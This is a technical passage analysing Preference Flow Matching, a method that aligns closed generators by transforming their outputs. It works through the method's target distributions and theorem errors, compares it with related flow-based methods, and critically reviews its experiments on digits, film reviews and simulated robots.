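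Any re-matching of preference data has to take the prompts into account. *The Curse of Conditions* (2025) examines optimal transport that ignores a sample's condition, such as its image class. The network is then trained on a skewed set of starting points for each condition but used on the full set, which makes its results worse. The paper fixes this by including the condition when scoring each possible match. If a preference dataset has only one pair per prompt, re-matching within a prompt is impossible.

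The velocity network also needs the prompt $x$ as input. Perera and colleagues point out that without the condition as input, flow matching guarantees the right distribution only for all the samples pooled together. A PFM network that didn't receive $x$ could turn a draft about a cold shower into an excellent apology for a noisy room, as long as the replies to all complaints had the right distribution overall.

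### A forerunner that used diffusion

Before PFM, *Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to turn worse samples into better ones for simulated robots. The samples were trajectories, which are recordings of a robot's states and actions over a whole attempt at a task. The study used preference labels for only 15 pairs of trajectories in each walking or running task and 30 in each robot-arm task. In the main experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so these results don't show how well the method copes with inconsistent human judges.

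There were too few pairs to train a large generative model directly, so Zhang and colleagues first used them, with the Bradley-Terry formula, to train a model that scores trajectories. They scored the unlabelled trajectories and sorted them into blocks from worst to best. Each training pair consisted of one trajectory from a block and one from the block above it, which kept the improvement fairly constant across pairs. PFM doesn't control the size of the improvement, so one winner may be slightly better than its loser while another is far better.

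A diffusion model then learned to generate the better trajectory of each pair. It starts from Gaussian noise and receives the worse trajectory as an extra input, whereas PFM starts from the worse output. Zhang and colleagues fed their highest-scoring trajectories through the model several times. In a task with a hopping robot, this raised the average return, which is the total reward over an attempt, from 1,441 to 3,079. The best return rose only from 3,189 to 3,295, so most of the gain came from bringing mediocre attempts closer to the best ones.

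Finally, they trained an ordinary controller to imitate the improved trajectories. On the walking and running tasks it scored 85.5 on average, compared with 79.5 for the best other method that learned from preferences. On the robot-arm tasks it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 37%. One of these tasks was putting a nut on a peg, where it succeeded only 2% of the time. Training took about two days on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

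The diffusion model is no longer used once the controller is ready. This saves a lot of computation, because controllers that use diffusion often need 5 to 100 network evaluations for each action, according to Nahim and colleagues. PFM's network stays in use because the customer cannot train the closed generator on the improved outputs. A hotel could follow the older method only by collecting improved replies and training an open-weight model to imitate them.

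### Methods with similar names

Many image generators are flow models, which start from Gaussian noise and follow a learned velocity field to a finished picture. Unlike Preference Flow Matching, several recent methods use preferences to change that field, so a customer who receives only the finished picture can't use them.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, train the generator's own field on a fixed set of preference pairs. Every training path connects noise to an image, and the loser is the image end of a path instead of its start. The method combines the field in training, $v_\theta$, with a slowly updated copy of it, $v_{\text{old}}$, to form two fields:

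$$v_{\text{win}} = v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v_{\text{lose}} = v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

Training fits $v_{\text{win}}$ to the winners and $v_{\text{lose}}$ to the losers. Because the two fields lie on opposite sides of $v_{\text{old}}$, fitting $v_{\text{lose}}$ to the losers also helps push $v_\theta$ away from those samples. Here $\beta$ sets how far apart the fields are and is not the penalty in the RLHF objective. The method needs no new samples during training, but it needs the generator's weights.

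PC-Flow is closer to an external transformation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PC-Flow*, leave the generator's weights alone and train a separate classifier $S$ on preference pairs to score how desirable a partly finished image is. At every sampling step they add a correction to the generator's velocity $v_\phi$:

$$v_{\text{new}}(x_t, t) = v_\phi(x_t, t) + \gamma\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t} \ln S(x_t)$$

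In this formula $x_t$ is the unfinished image, the gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction where the classifier's score rises fastest, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Wang and colleagues applied this correction to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium over 50 sampling steps. A customer would need access to the internal sampling process to intercept the image at each step.

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces VGG-Flow, which also needs access to the model's weights. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3 with a reward model instead of using preference pairs directly. It trains the difference between the new velocity field and the original one to follow the gradient of a value function, which balances the expected reward against the distance from the original field. In one test, 400 training updates raised a score for visual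 appeal from 5.99 to 8.24, while a measure of the images' diversity fell only from 23.1 to 22.1.

| Method | Where a path starts | What training changes | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFM | A finished output | A separate velocity network | Finished outputs |
| PC-Flow | Gaussian noise | A separate classifier | Every sampling step |
| FlowCPO | Gaussian noise | The generator's velocity field | Full weights |
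| VGG-Flow | Gaussian noise | The generator's velocity field | Full weights |

A customer can also apply PFM after any of the other three methods. For example, if a provider has tuned its image generator with one of them, the customer can train a PFM network on preference pairs from the tuned model.

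## What does the learned flow aim at, and what do the theorems guarantee?

PFM's target is the winner distribution, $p_1$. When both drafts in a pair come from the generator, a winner only has to beat one other draft, so the target is modest. In use, the flow produces a different distribution, because it starts from ordinary drafts instead of losers. Most of the calculations below are not in the PFM paper, but they follow from its definitions.

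### The target is the better of two drafts

Suppose the generator produces both drafts independently for the same prompt, and the judge has to choose one. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that an output $y$ beats a fresh draft:

$$w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

An output can win a pair as the first draft or as the second, and each of these has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$. The same reasoning with $1-w$ gives the losers:

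$$p_1(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad p_0(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1 - w(y)\big)$$

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* omits the factor of 2 from these formulas. The factor is 2 because the judge picks exactly one winner per pair, so the average of $w$ over the generator's drafts is always one half.

If the judge always picks the better of two drafts, $p_1$ is the best-of-two distribution. In the hotel example, one draft in five apologises. If the manager always prefers an apology, and tosses a coin when both drafts apologise or neither does, then $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the winning drafts apologise, and PFM aims for that share.

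The win rate of $p_1$ against the generator depends only on how much $w$ varies between drafts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_1}[w(y)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[w(y)^2] = \tfrac12 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

Without noise or ties, $w(y)$ is the fraction of drafts that rank below $y$. It is then uniform between 0 and 1 with a variance of 1/12, so the win rate is 2/3. The KL divergence from the generator is

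$$\int_0^1 2w \ln(2w)\,dw = \ln 2 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.193 \text{ nats.}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version. Best-of-$n$ has a win rate of at most $n/(n+1)$ and a divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Earlier papers treated the divergence bound as exact, but ties and very common outputs make the true value smaller. In the hotel example, where most comparisons are ties, the target has a win rate of 58% and a divergence of 0.07 nats.

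A judge who makes mistakes also weakens the target. If the judge picks the worse draft 20% of the time, the winners beat a fresh draft in 60% of cases by true quality, and in 56% according to the same judge. No judge can raise the target above 2/3, because the drafts in any group win only half of their comparisons with one another, which limits how many can have a $w$ near 1.

These limits apply only when the generator writes both drafts. If hotel staff write the winners, $p_1$ can be far better than anything the generator would produce.

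### Theorem 4.1 and reward overfitting

In Theorem 4.1, Kim and colleagues prove that $p_1$ is the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln w(y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\ln w$ as the reward and the penalty strength $\beta$ fixed at 1. For any $\pi$, the objective equals $-\ln 2 - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_1)$, so it is largest when $\pi = p_1$.

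The theorem is correct, but it describes the winners in the data and would hold even if nobody trained a flow. The same argument works for any distribution that reweights the generator's outputs, with the logarithm of the reweighting as the reward. The informative part of the theorem is therefore the specific reward it gives.

Although PFM's target corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1, it is weaker than RLHF's at $\beta = 1$ because the rewards differ. In the earlier hotel example, where an apology has a reward of 1 and any other draft 0, RLHF's target at $\beta = 1$ has 40% apologies, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the original model. PFM's target, based on the same manager's Bradley-Terry choices, has 27% apologies and a divergence of 0.016 nats. RLHF users can lower $\beta$ to get more apologies, but PFM has no such setting.

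Kim and colleagues emphasise the case of deterministic preferences, where one output always beats another. The reward in RLHF corresponds to the log-odds of winning, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is infinite at $P = 1$. If the manager always prefers an apology, the best RLHF distribution has 100% apologies whatever $\beta$ is, and the penalty has no effect. PFM averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so its reward $\ln w$ is never above 0, and the target stays at 36%.

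This difference also matters when the true preference isn't deterministic. Most pairs get a single label, so the winner's observed win rate is 100%, and a flexible reward model can fit that by making the reward gap very large. PFM doesn't estimate the win rate. It takes one example of a loser and one of a winner from each label, so a wrong label adds one wrong example.

From this, Kim and colleagues conclude that PFM is robust to reward overfitting. The theorem supports the narrower claim that decisive preferences can't drive the target to an extreme. Overfitting also happens when a network learns chance patterns in a small dataset, and the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the exact $p_1$. Like a reward model, a velocity network must extrapolate in regions with few training examples. With only one pair per prompt, it may also learn to reproduce incidental features of the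 winner, such as an offer of a refund.

PFM's target is also so close to the generator that it leaves little room for over-optimisation. An RLHF model that stopped after moving 0.19 nats from the generator might also avoid most over-optimisation, so a fair comparison would keep both methods at the same distance from the generator.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a fine-tuning method, also has a bounded objective because its reward is $w$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) give its solution in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. When the comparison drafts come from the generator, the solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$ in the notation used here. For the manager who always prefers apologies, 29% of its outputs are apologies at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.1$. IPO keeps the adjustable penalty, but it requires access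 to the generator's weights.

### What happens when the flow starts from ordinary drafts

Adding the formulas for $p_0$ and $p_1$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \tfrac12\,p_0 + \tfrac12\,p_1$$

Half of the ordinary drafts are distributed like losers and half like winners. An exact flow $f$ turns the losers into $p_1$, as intended. It also moves the winners, which it was never meant to receive:

$$\text{output} = \tfrac12\,p_1 + \tfrac12\,f(p_1)$$

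Here $f(p_1)$ is the distribution of winners after the flow has moved them again. This is the source mismatch in PFM, and more data or a better network doesn't remove it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that $p_0$ is unavailable in use. They argue that PFM still produces exactly $p_1$ if preferences are noisy enough for the losers and winners to overlap. Their reasoning is that any draft could then have been a loser, so the flow has learned a path from it to something better. (The condition they print is the wrong way round: it requires every possible loser to be a possible winner, while the argument needs every possible winner to be a possible loser.)

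Overlap ensures that the network has seen training examples near every starting point, but not that the outputs occur in the right proportions. If the outputs followed $p_1$ exactly, the flow would carry both $p_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $p_1$. An exact flow is reversible, so $p_0$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would have to be the same distribution. That happens only if the judge has no preference on average, with $w = \tfrac12$ for every draft, so the guarantee fails for any other $w$.

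A simple case shows by how much. Let each output be a single number, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the judge always prefer the higher one. Then $w(y) = y$, the losers have density $2(1-y)$ and the winners have density $2y$, so they overlap everywhere in between. Paths on a line can't cross, so the flow keeps the outputs in order and takes each loser to the winner of the same rank. The fraction of losers below $y$ is $2y - y^2$, and the fraction of winners below $z$ is $z^2$. Setting these equal gives the map:

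$$f(y) = \sqrt{2y - y^2}$$

The average output is the area under this curve, a quarter circle of radius 1, so it equals $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$ (here $\pi$ is the usual 3.14). The target's average is 0.667. The half of the drafts distributed like losers also averages 0.667, while the other half averages 0.904.

In this example an output's value is also its chance of beating a fresh draft, so the averages are win rates:

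| Distribution | Win rate against a fresh draft | KL divergence from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts | 50% | 0 |
| PFM's target, $p_1$ | 66.7% | 0.193 nats |
| PFM started from ordinary drafts | 78.5% | 0.693 nats |
| Best-of-four | 80% | 0.636 nats |

The mismatch makes the outputs better than the target's here, but it also moves them more than three times as far from the generator. Best-of-four wins more often and stays closer to the generator, though it needs four drafts and a scorer. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small divergence is desirable because it means the model largely keeps its existing capabilities. The target $p_1$ at most doubles the probability of any output, but the actual flow more than doubles the density of every output above 0.894.

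The example also favours PFM, because higher is always better and the scale ends at 1. Moving a good real draft further in the direction of winners may overshoot, so a reply that already contains an apology might end up with two. In a test with a simulated walking robot, Kim and colleagues got higher scores when they started from true losers than when they started from ordinary samples.

In theory, changing the training data would remove the mismatch, although PFM doesn't do this. For each pair, the customer could start the line at the loser half the time and at the winner the other half, and always end it at the winner. The starting points would then follow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ exactly. Half of the training examples would have zero velocity, which would train the network to move good drafts less. In the uniform case, the map becomes $\sqrt{y}$ and the average output is exactly 2/3. A draft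 at 0.9 would move to 0.949, compared with 0.995 under ordinary PFM.

### Beating a fresh draft and beating your own

In the uniform case, $\sqrt{2y - y^2}$ is larger than $y$ for every $y$ strictly between 0 and 1, so every rewrite beats the draft it came from. A judge will therefore report a win rate of 100% when comparing each rewrite with its own draft, but 78.5% when comparing the rewrites with fresh drafts.

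The paired comparison sets each rewrite against its own draft, which removes the randomness of drawing a separate draft to compare it with. A draft at 0.1 improves greatly, to 0.436, but still loses to more than half of fresh drafts. The paired rate is the relevant one for the hotel manager deciding whether to send the rewrite or the original. It can't be compared with the win rates of best-of-$n$ or a fine-tuned model, because Beirami and colleagues, like Zhang and Ranganath, define the win rate on independent draws.

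The two rates can differ even more if preferences are cyclic. Suppose the drafts are rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, and a transformation turns scissors into rock, rock into paper, and paper into scissors. Every output beats its own draft. But the outputs have the same distribution as the drafts, so their win rate against fresh drafts is 50%.

### Running the flow more than once

A user can feed the output back into the same flow. In the uniform case, a draft at 0.1 moves to 0.436, then 0.826, then 0.985. After two passes the average output is about 0.95, and with further passes every output approaches 1.

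Kim and colleagues also propose a more expensive method. After the first round, the customer collects new pairs from the improved outputs, has the judge label them, and trains a new flow. In their analysis, the winners of one round become the starting distribution of the next:

$$p^{(n)}(y) = 2\,p^{(n-1)}(y)\,w_{n-1}(y), \qquad p^{(0)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $w_{n-1}(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a sample from the previous round's distribution, so each round compares $y$ with better samples than the last. If the judge always picks the better output, the winner of the second round is the better of two winners, which is the best of four drafts. After $n$ rounds the target is best-of-$2^n$. Three rounds give a win rate of 88.9% at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats, and ten rounds give 99.9% at 5.93 nats.

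The formula assumes that each flow reaches its target exactly, but the customer's outputs after a round come from a flow with source mismatch. In the uniform case, training a second flow on fresh labels for those outputs gives $\sqrt{2y-y^2}$ again, so retraining has the same effect as reusing the first flow. The average after two rounds is again about 0.95, while the formula predicts 0.8, the best-of-four average. With noisy labels, or outputs that vary in more than one dimension, the second flow will generally differ from the first.

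### Does Theorem 4.2 identify the right limit?

According to Theorem 4.2, repeated rounds of the idealised formula converge to the uniform distribution over the outputs with the highest $w$, measured against the original generator. Kim and colleagues interpret this as solving the RLHF problem with the penalty reduced to zero.

The claim of a uniform limit fails in a small example. Suppose two equally good outputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a worse output has probability 0.6. The judge always prefers a good output to the worse one and chooses between equally good outputs with equal probability.

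| Round | Good output A | Good output B | Worse output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.218 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.737 | 0.246 | 0.017 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

Each round multiplies an output's probability by $2w$, and equally good outputs have the same $w$. A therefore stays three times as common as B, so their probabilities can't converge to 0.5 each.

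*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the correct result for judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. It studies generators that retrain on outputs their users have picked. When users pick one of two outputs, the formula is the same as that of Kim and colleagues. If the original generator gives the highest-reward outputs a positive probability, the limit of repeated retraining is the original distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled to total 1.

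The proof of Theorem 4.2 has several errors. One step sets the probability that one sample from the limit beats another to 1, but with a forced choice that probability is 1/2 for any distribution. The proof also assumes that if some of the rounds approach a distribution, another round must leave that distribution unchanged, which isn't true in general. Even an unchanged distribution need not be good, because another round also leaves a generator unchanged if it always writes the same bad reply. The version published at NeurIPS has the same proof, and its checklist is marked "Yes" for whether the proofs are complete and correct.

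The theorem can also predict the wrong output when there are no ties or cycles. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B always beats C. The generator writes A and B 20% of the time each, and C 60% of the time. Against these drafts, A has a $w$ of 0.58 and B has a $w$ of 0.78, mostly because B always beats C. The theorem therefore predicts that only B will remain. B leads at first and reaches 59% after four rounds. But by then C has almost disappeared, and B loses to A more often than it wins. A's share increases in every round and approaches 100%.

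Chen and colleagues discuss a condition that rules this out, called strong transitivity: an output's advantage never shrinks as its opponents get worse. The example breaks this condition because A beats C by less than B does. They prove that under strongly transitive preferences, IPO ranks outputs in the right order for any mixture of comparison drafts. Since IPO ranks by $w$, the best output then has the highest $w$ in every round. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy the condition, so for them Theorem 4.2 gives the right set of outputs and is wrong only about their proportions. But Kim and colleagues present not needing the Bradley-Terry assumption as one of PFM's advantages, and without that or a similar assumption the theorem can fail completely.

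### When preferences go in circles

If preferences are cyclic, repeated rounds may never settle. The manager's preferences could become cyclic if different qualities decide different comparisons. One reply might beat a second because it is warmer, the second might beat a third because it is shorter, and the third might beat the first because it says when the plumber is coming. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cyclic test data this way, comparing answers on a different quality in each pair.

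Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If $r$, $s$ and $p$ are the current shares of rock, scissors and paper, one round changes them to

$$r' = r(1 + s - p), \qquad s' = s(1 + p - r), \qquad p' = p(1 + r - s)$$

With equal shares nothing changes. Starting from 50% rock, 30% scissors and 20% paper, paper has the highest $w$ (0.60), so Theorem 4.2 predicts that paper will take over. The shares do this instead:

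| Round | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| 10 | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| 16 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |

Once paper is common, scissors wins most of its comparisons and replaces paper, and then rock replaces scissors. The kind of reply the customer gets would depend on when the rounds stopped.

Paul Stein and Stanisław Ulam studied this process on the computers at Los Alamos in the 1950s. According to Long and Wagner's *The performance guarantee of randomized perfect voting trees* (2019), it cycles forever, with each of the three options in turn coming close to total dominance, unless one option is missing or all three have equal shares. The averages over the rounds don't converge either. *Volterra Evolution Algebras and Their Graphs* (2019) credits Zakharevich with disproving, in 1977, Ulam's conjecture that such averages always converge. A later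 theorem in the same paper extends the failure to weaker cycles, in which each option beats the next only somewhat more than half the time.

Long and Wagner studied knockout tournaments, which are closely related to PFM. If the judge always gives the same answer for the same pair, the winner after $n$ rounds of the idealised formula has the same distribution as the winner of a knockout among $2^n$ random drafts. If all options are equally common initially, the output with the highest $w$ is the option that beats the most others. *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees*, by Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky, had already shown that such knockouts can become arbitrarily bad at finding that option as rounds are added. More rounds therefore don't guarantee a better result by Theorem 4.2's standard.

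Fine-tuning in repeated rounds has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated IPO can oscillate under cyclic preferences when the updates are aggressive and most of the new samples come from the latest model, and they find similar behaviour for DPO. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

Some methods have a different goal for cyclic preferences. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) aims for the von Neumann winner, a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, this is an equal mixture of the three options. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a fine-tuning method whose final model provably converges to such a winner. Repeated PFM would stay at the equal mixture if it started there, but if it started at any other mixture of all three options, it would move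 away from the equal one.

### How repeated rounds reduce variety

Even when the rounds converge, they remove variety. If one reply is slightly better than all the others, the idealised process eventually sends only that reply to everyone with the same complaint. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under Bradley-Terry preferences, the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, rises in each round by at least half its variance divided by its largest possible value. The process therefore keeps improving until all its outputs have the same reward. Several equally good replies can remain, but a reply that was rare at the start stays rare.

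Running more rounds acts much like weakening the penalty in RLHF. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the user picks from a very large batch instead of a pair, $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with penalty strength $\beta = 1/t$. Picking from pairs changes the distribution less per round, because it can at most double an output's probability. A customer who wants varied outputs can therefore stop after fewer rounds.

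Another option is to keep adding samples from the original generator. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the KL divergence from the original distribution bounded, while the average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than at the start. In the example with two good outputs, if half of each round's targets are winners and half are unselected drafts from the original generator, the worse output settles at 37% instead of disappearing. Mixing in original samples therefore gives up a good deal of quality for stability.

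Using judges who disagree may also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, selection by several reward functions settles on a mixture of outputs that score well under different rewards. A hotel could have several staff members label the pairs, but the proof concerns retrained generators, and nobody has tested this approach with PFM.

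The opposite can happen if the outputs a judge sees change the judge's taste. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users come to prefer the features of the outputs they receive. Any single output can then be a stable end point, where the model produces only that output and users prefer it. A manager who has read hundreds of nearly identical apologies may come to think an apology should sound like that, and the manager's fresh labels would then no longer correct the flow.

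## How well has Preference Flow Matching worked in experiments?

In its published experiments, PFM raised the average scores of three kinds of small generator and did about as well as fine-tuning them. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* reports these experiments, which cover handwritten digits, film reviews and simulated robots. Programs supplied all the preference labels, and the researchers had full access to every generator. Each run took no more than a few hours on a single Titan RTX graphics card.

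### Points on a plane and handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues first tested PFM on outputs made of two numbers, which can be plotted as points on a plane. The true reward had eight separate peaks, and the generator's points left parts of the plane empty. A reward model trained on the preference pairs was badly wrong in the empty parts, and RLHF moved the generator's outputs there. DPO also failed to find the preferred areas. PFM's points resembled the winners in the data, and five rounds of PFM improved them further. Kim and colleagues reported these results only as plots, without scores. They also tested RLHF and DPO at only one penalty strength, $\beta = 1$, so a stronger penalty might have kept those methods' outputs closer to the data.

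The digit experiment used a DCGAN, an image generator that turns random numbers into a picture in one pass. The prompt was a digit from 0 to 9. For each pair of pictures, a small digit-recognition network called LeNet estimated the probability that each one showed the requested digit, and these probabilities determined the preference. They also seem to be the basis of the scores:

| Images | Preference score |
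|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | 0.839 |
| Generator fine-tuned with DPO | 0.894 |
| Generator fine-tuned with DPO, very small $\beta$ | 0.540 |
| Generator fine-tuned with RLHF | 0.917 |
| Unchanged generator with PFM | 0.984 |
| Unchanged generator with two rounds of PFM | 0.9996 |
| Losers in the training pairs | 0.395 |
| Winners in the training pairs | 0.998 |

With a very small $\beta$, DPO made the generator much worse than it had been at the start. PFM has no $\beta$ to set too low, which is a practical advantage. The other DPO score is harder to interpret because the DPO loss requires the probability of each output, which a DCGAN can't provide, and the paper doesn't explain how the team dealt with this.

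The scores are also inconsistent. If both pictures in every pair came from the generator, as the paper describes, the generator's average score should be halfway between the losers' and winners' averages, which is 0.696, not 0.839. Even if every winner had a perfect score of 1, the losers would have to average at least 0.678. Perhaps each score covers only a few pictures and is therefore imprecise. Or perhaps the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, which would have given the flow a better target than the better of two ordinary drafts. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures or a margin of error. Its appendix mentions five random seeds for this experiment, but in a sentence about "episodes returns", which only the robot tasks have.

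Using LeNet as both labeller and scorer is another weakness. A flow can raise LeNet's probability by drawing clearer digits or by adding faint patterns that LeNet responds to. The paper's example pictures are some evidence that the digits got clearer, but Kim and colleagues didn't report scores from a second classifier or from people.

### Film reviews

For text, Kim and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, after fine-tuning it on IMDB film reviews. They aimed to make its reviews more positive. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the outputs. They compared the results with those of the same GPT-2 fine-tuned by RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

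A pretrained autoencoder turned each review into 1,024 numbers for the flow to change, and then back into text. Kim and colleagues applied the flow either once or five times in a row. They then scored 100 reviews from each system and asked GPT-4 to compare reviews from different systems:

| System | Mean classifier score | GPT-4 win rate against PPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.36 | 0% | 0–4% |
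| GPT-2 with one pass of PFM | 0.64 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-2 with five passes of PFM | 2.75 | 85% | 77–91% |
| PPO | 2.02 | | |
| PPO with one pass of PFM | 2.18 | 99% | 95–100% |
| PPO with five passes of PFM | 2.79 | 100% | 96–100% |

The intervals are calculated from the 100 comparisons and aren't in the paper. They are narrow enough to show that one pass was worse than PPO and five passes were better, at least for this one trained flow. They don't include the variation from retraining the flow or the PPO model, which the paper doesn't report for this experiment.

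The five passes reuse the same flow, which Kim and colleagues found worked better than collecting new labels and training a new flow for each round. Their convergence theorem is about retraining the flow, so it doesn't apply to their best result on text.

Five passes may also erase much of the original draft. The average scores of GPT-2 and PPO differ by 2.38 before any passes and by only 0.04 after five. This could happen because the classifier's scores have a ceiling, or because the flow turns every draft into much the same enthusiastic review. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how varied the final reviews are and how much of each draft they keep, and the paper reports neither.

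Both GPT-4 and the classifier judged only sentiment. GPT-4 was asked, "Which of the two movie reviews has a more positive sentiment?" A review could therefore win by being more positive, even if it was about the wrong film or barely readable. The training data makes a change of film more likely. It consists of random pairs of IMDB reviews, most of them probably about different films, so the flow has no reason to learn to keep the film the same.

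It is also unclear how the reviews were paired for comparison. One pass of PFM raised PPO's average score by only 0.16, but GPT-4 preferred the result 99 times out of 100. That is plausible if GPT-4 compared each rewrite with the draft it came from, but would be surprising if the two reviews were unrelated. The paper also doesn't mention swapping the order of the reviews, a common precaution because language models sometimes favour an answer for its position.

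GPT-2 wrote none of the reviews in the training pairs, so the theorem about the better of two drafts doesn't describe the flow's target here. Yet the flow improved the scores of both GPT-2 and the PPO model without training on either model's drafts. This is some evidence that a transformation can still work when the generator changes. The change was small, though, because both models were versions of GPT-2 that wrote IMDB-style reviews.

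#### How small is the added model?

Kim and colleagues emphasise that PFM trains 1.5 million weights, about 1.2% of the 124 million in GPT-2. That count is accurate for what they trained, but it leaves out the autoencoder, which has to run on every draft. The autoencoder is a version of T5-large, a language model with about 770 million weights, so the complete transformation is roughly six times the size of the generator it corrects. It would be much smaller relative to a very large closed generator. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all 124 million weights either, because a developer can train a small adapter instead.

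The autoencoder also makes the scores harder to compare, because only PFM's reviews have passed through it. Separating the flow's effect from the autoencoder's would require encoding and decoding GPT-2's reviews without applying the flow, and the paper reports no such test.

### Simulated robots

The robot experiments are the most careful of the three, since each result is averaged over five runs and reported with a standard deviation. They use D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. Kim and colleagues chose four robots (ant, hopper, half-cheetah and walker) and three sets of recordings for each, made by controllers that acted at random, moderately well or expertly. Scores are normalised so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

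The generator here is a controller that proposes the robot's next actions. For each of the 12 datasets, Kim and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a base controller to imitate the recordings, a method called behaviour cloning.
2. They had it produce two sequences of actions from the same starting position, and preferred the sequence with the higher true reward. They collected 1,000 such pairs, with segments 10 steps long.
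3. They trained a flow from the losing sequences to the winning ones.
4. In use, the base controller proposed a sequence from the robot's current position, and the flow changed it before the robot acted.

The experiments compared Preference Flow Matching with a version of the base controller fine-tuned with DPO, and with a new controller trained only to imitate the winning sequences.

| Recordings | Base controller | DPO | PFM | Imitating the winners |
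|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.62 | 9.60 | 10.84 | 8.79 |
| Medium | 61.08 | 66.13 | 67.89 | 61.05 |
| Expert | 109.19 | 111.75 | 110.58 | 38.06 |
| All 12 datasets | 59.97 | 62.49 | 63.10 | 35.97 |

PFM beat the base controller on 10 of the 12 datasets. The average gain was 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 (estimated from the reported standard deviations, assuming independent runs). So PFM probably helped, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

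PFM's lead over DPO is only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so it doesn't show that either method is better. The lead also depends on one robot, the hopper. PFM beat DPO by 4.5 and 5.3 points on the random and medium hopper data, but DPO was ahead by an average of 0.24 points on the other ten datasets. DPO had an advantage in the set-up, because the team tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 and kept the best. A tie with DPO is still a good result for someone who can't fine-tune the generator.

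Kim and colleagues also describe PFM's results as less variable. The clearest example is the ant's medium dataset, where the standard deviation across runs was 2.5 for PFM, 13.9 for DPO and 21.5 for the base controller. But PFM varied less than DPO on only 7 of the 12 datasets. On the walker's medium dataset, PFM's standard deviation was 15.8, compared with 12.1 for DPO.

#### Did DPO fail through reward overfitting?

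Kim and colleagues analyse one attempt by the DPO-trained ant in which the reward implied by the model was often too high. They argue that such overestimates lead the robot to choose bad actions and fail. The example is useful for seeing how the problem could arise, but we can't tell from one attempt how often it does. Over the three ant datasets, DPO averaged 87.2 and PFM 86.9, so overfitting doesn't seem to have lowered DPO's scores much on this robot.

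#### Is the flow better than imitating the winners?

The controller that imitated the winners did very badly on the expert data. For the half-cheetah, for example, it scored 4.8, compared with 91.0 for the base controller. Kim and colleagues take the overall result as evidence that learning a flow is worthwhile.

The comparison with the imitator is weak because the imitator had to learn movement from 1,000 short segments, while the flow started from the proposals of a controller that had learned from the full recordings. Even so, the imitator got the highest score of any method on the ant's medium data (99.7) and the walker's random data (2.5). Training the base controller further on the winners would have been a stronger alternative. For a closed generator, a more relevant comparison would be a network that predicts the winner from the loser in one step, which would have shown whether the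 gradual path of a flow improves on a simpler external transformation. None of the three experiments includes such a network.

### Starting from true losers

PFM is trained to improve the less preferred output in each pair, but in use it receives ordinary outputs from the base model. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch on the walker task. They had the base controller propose two action sequences, used the true reward to identify the worse one, and gave that one to the flow. They also tested a method they call planning, which carries out the better sequence without using the flow.

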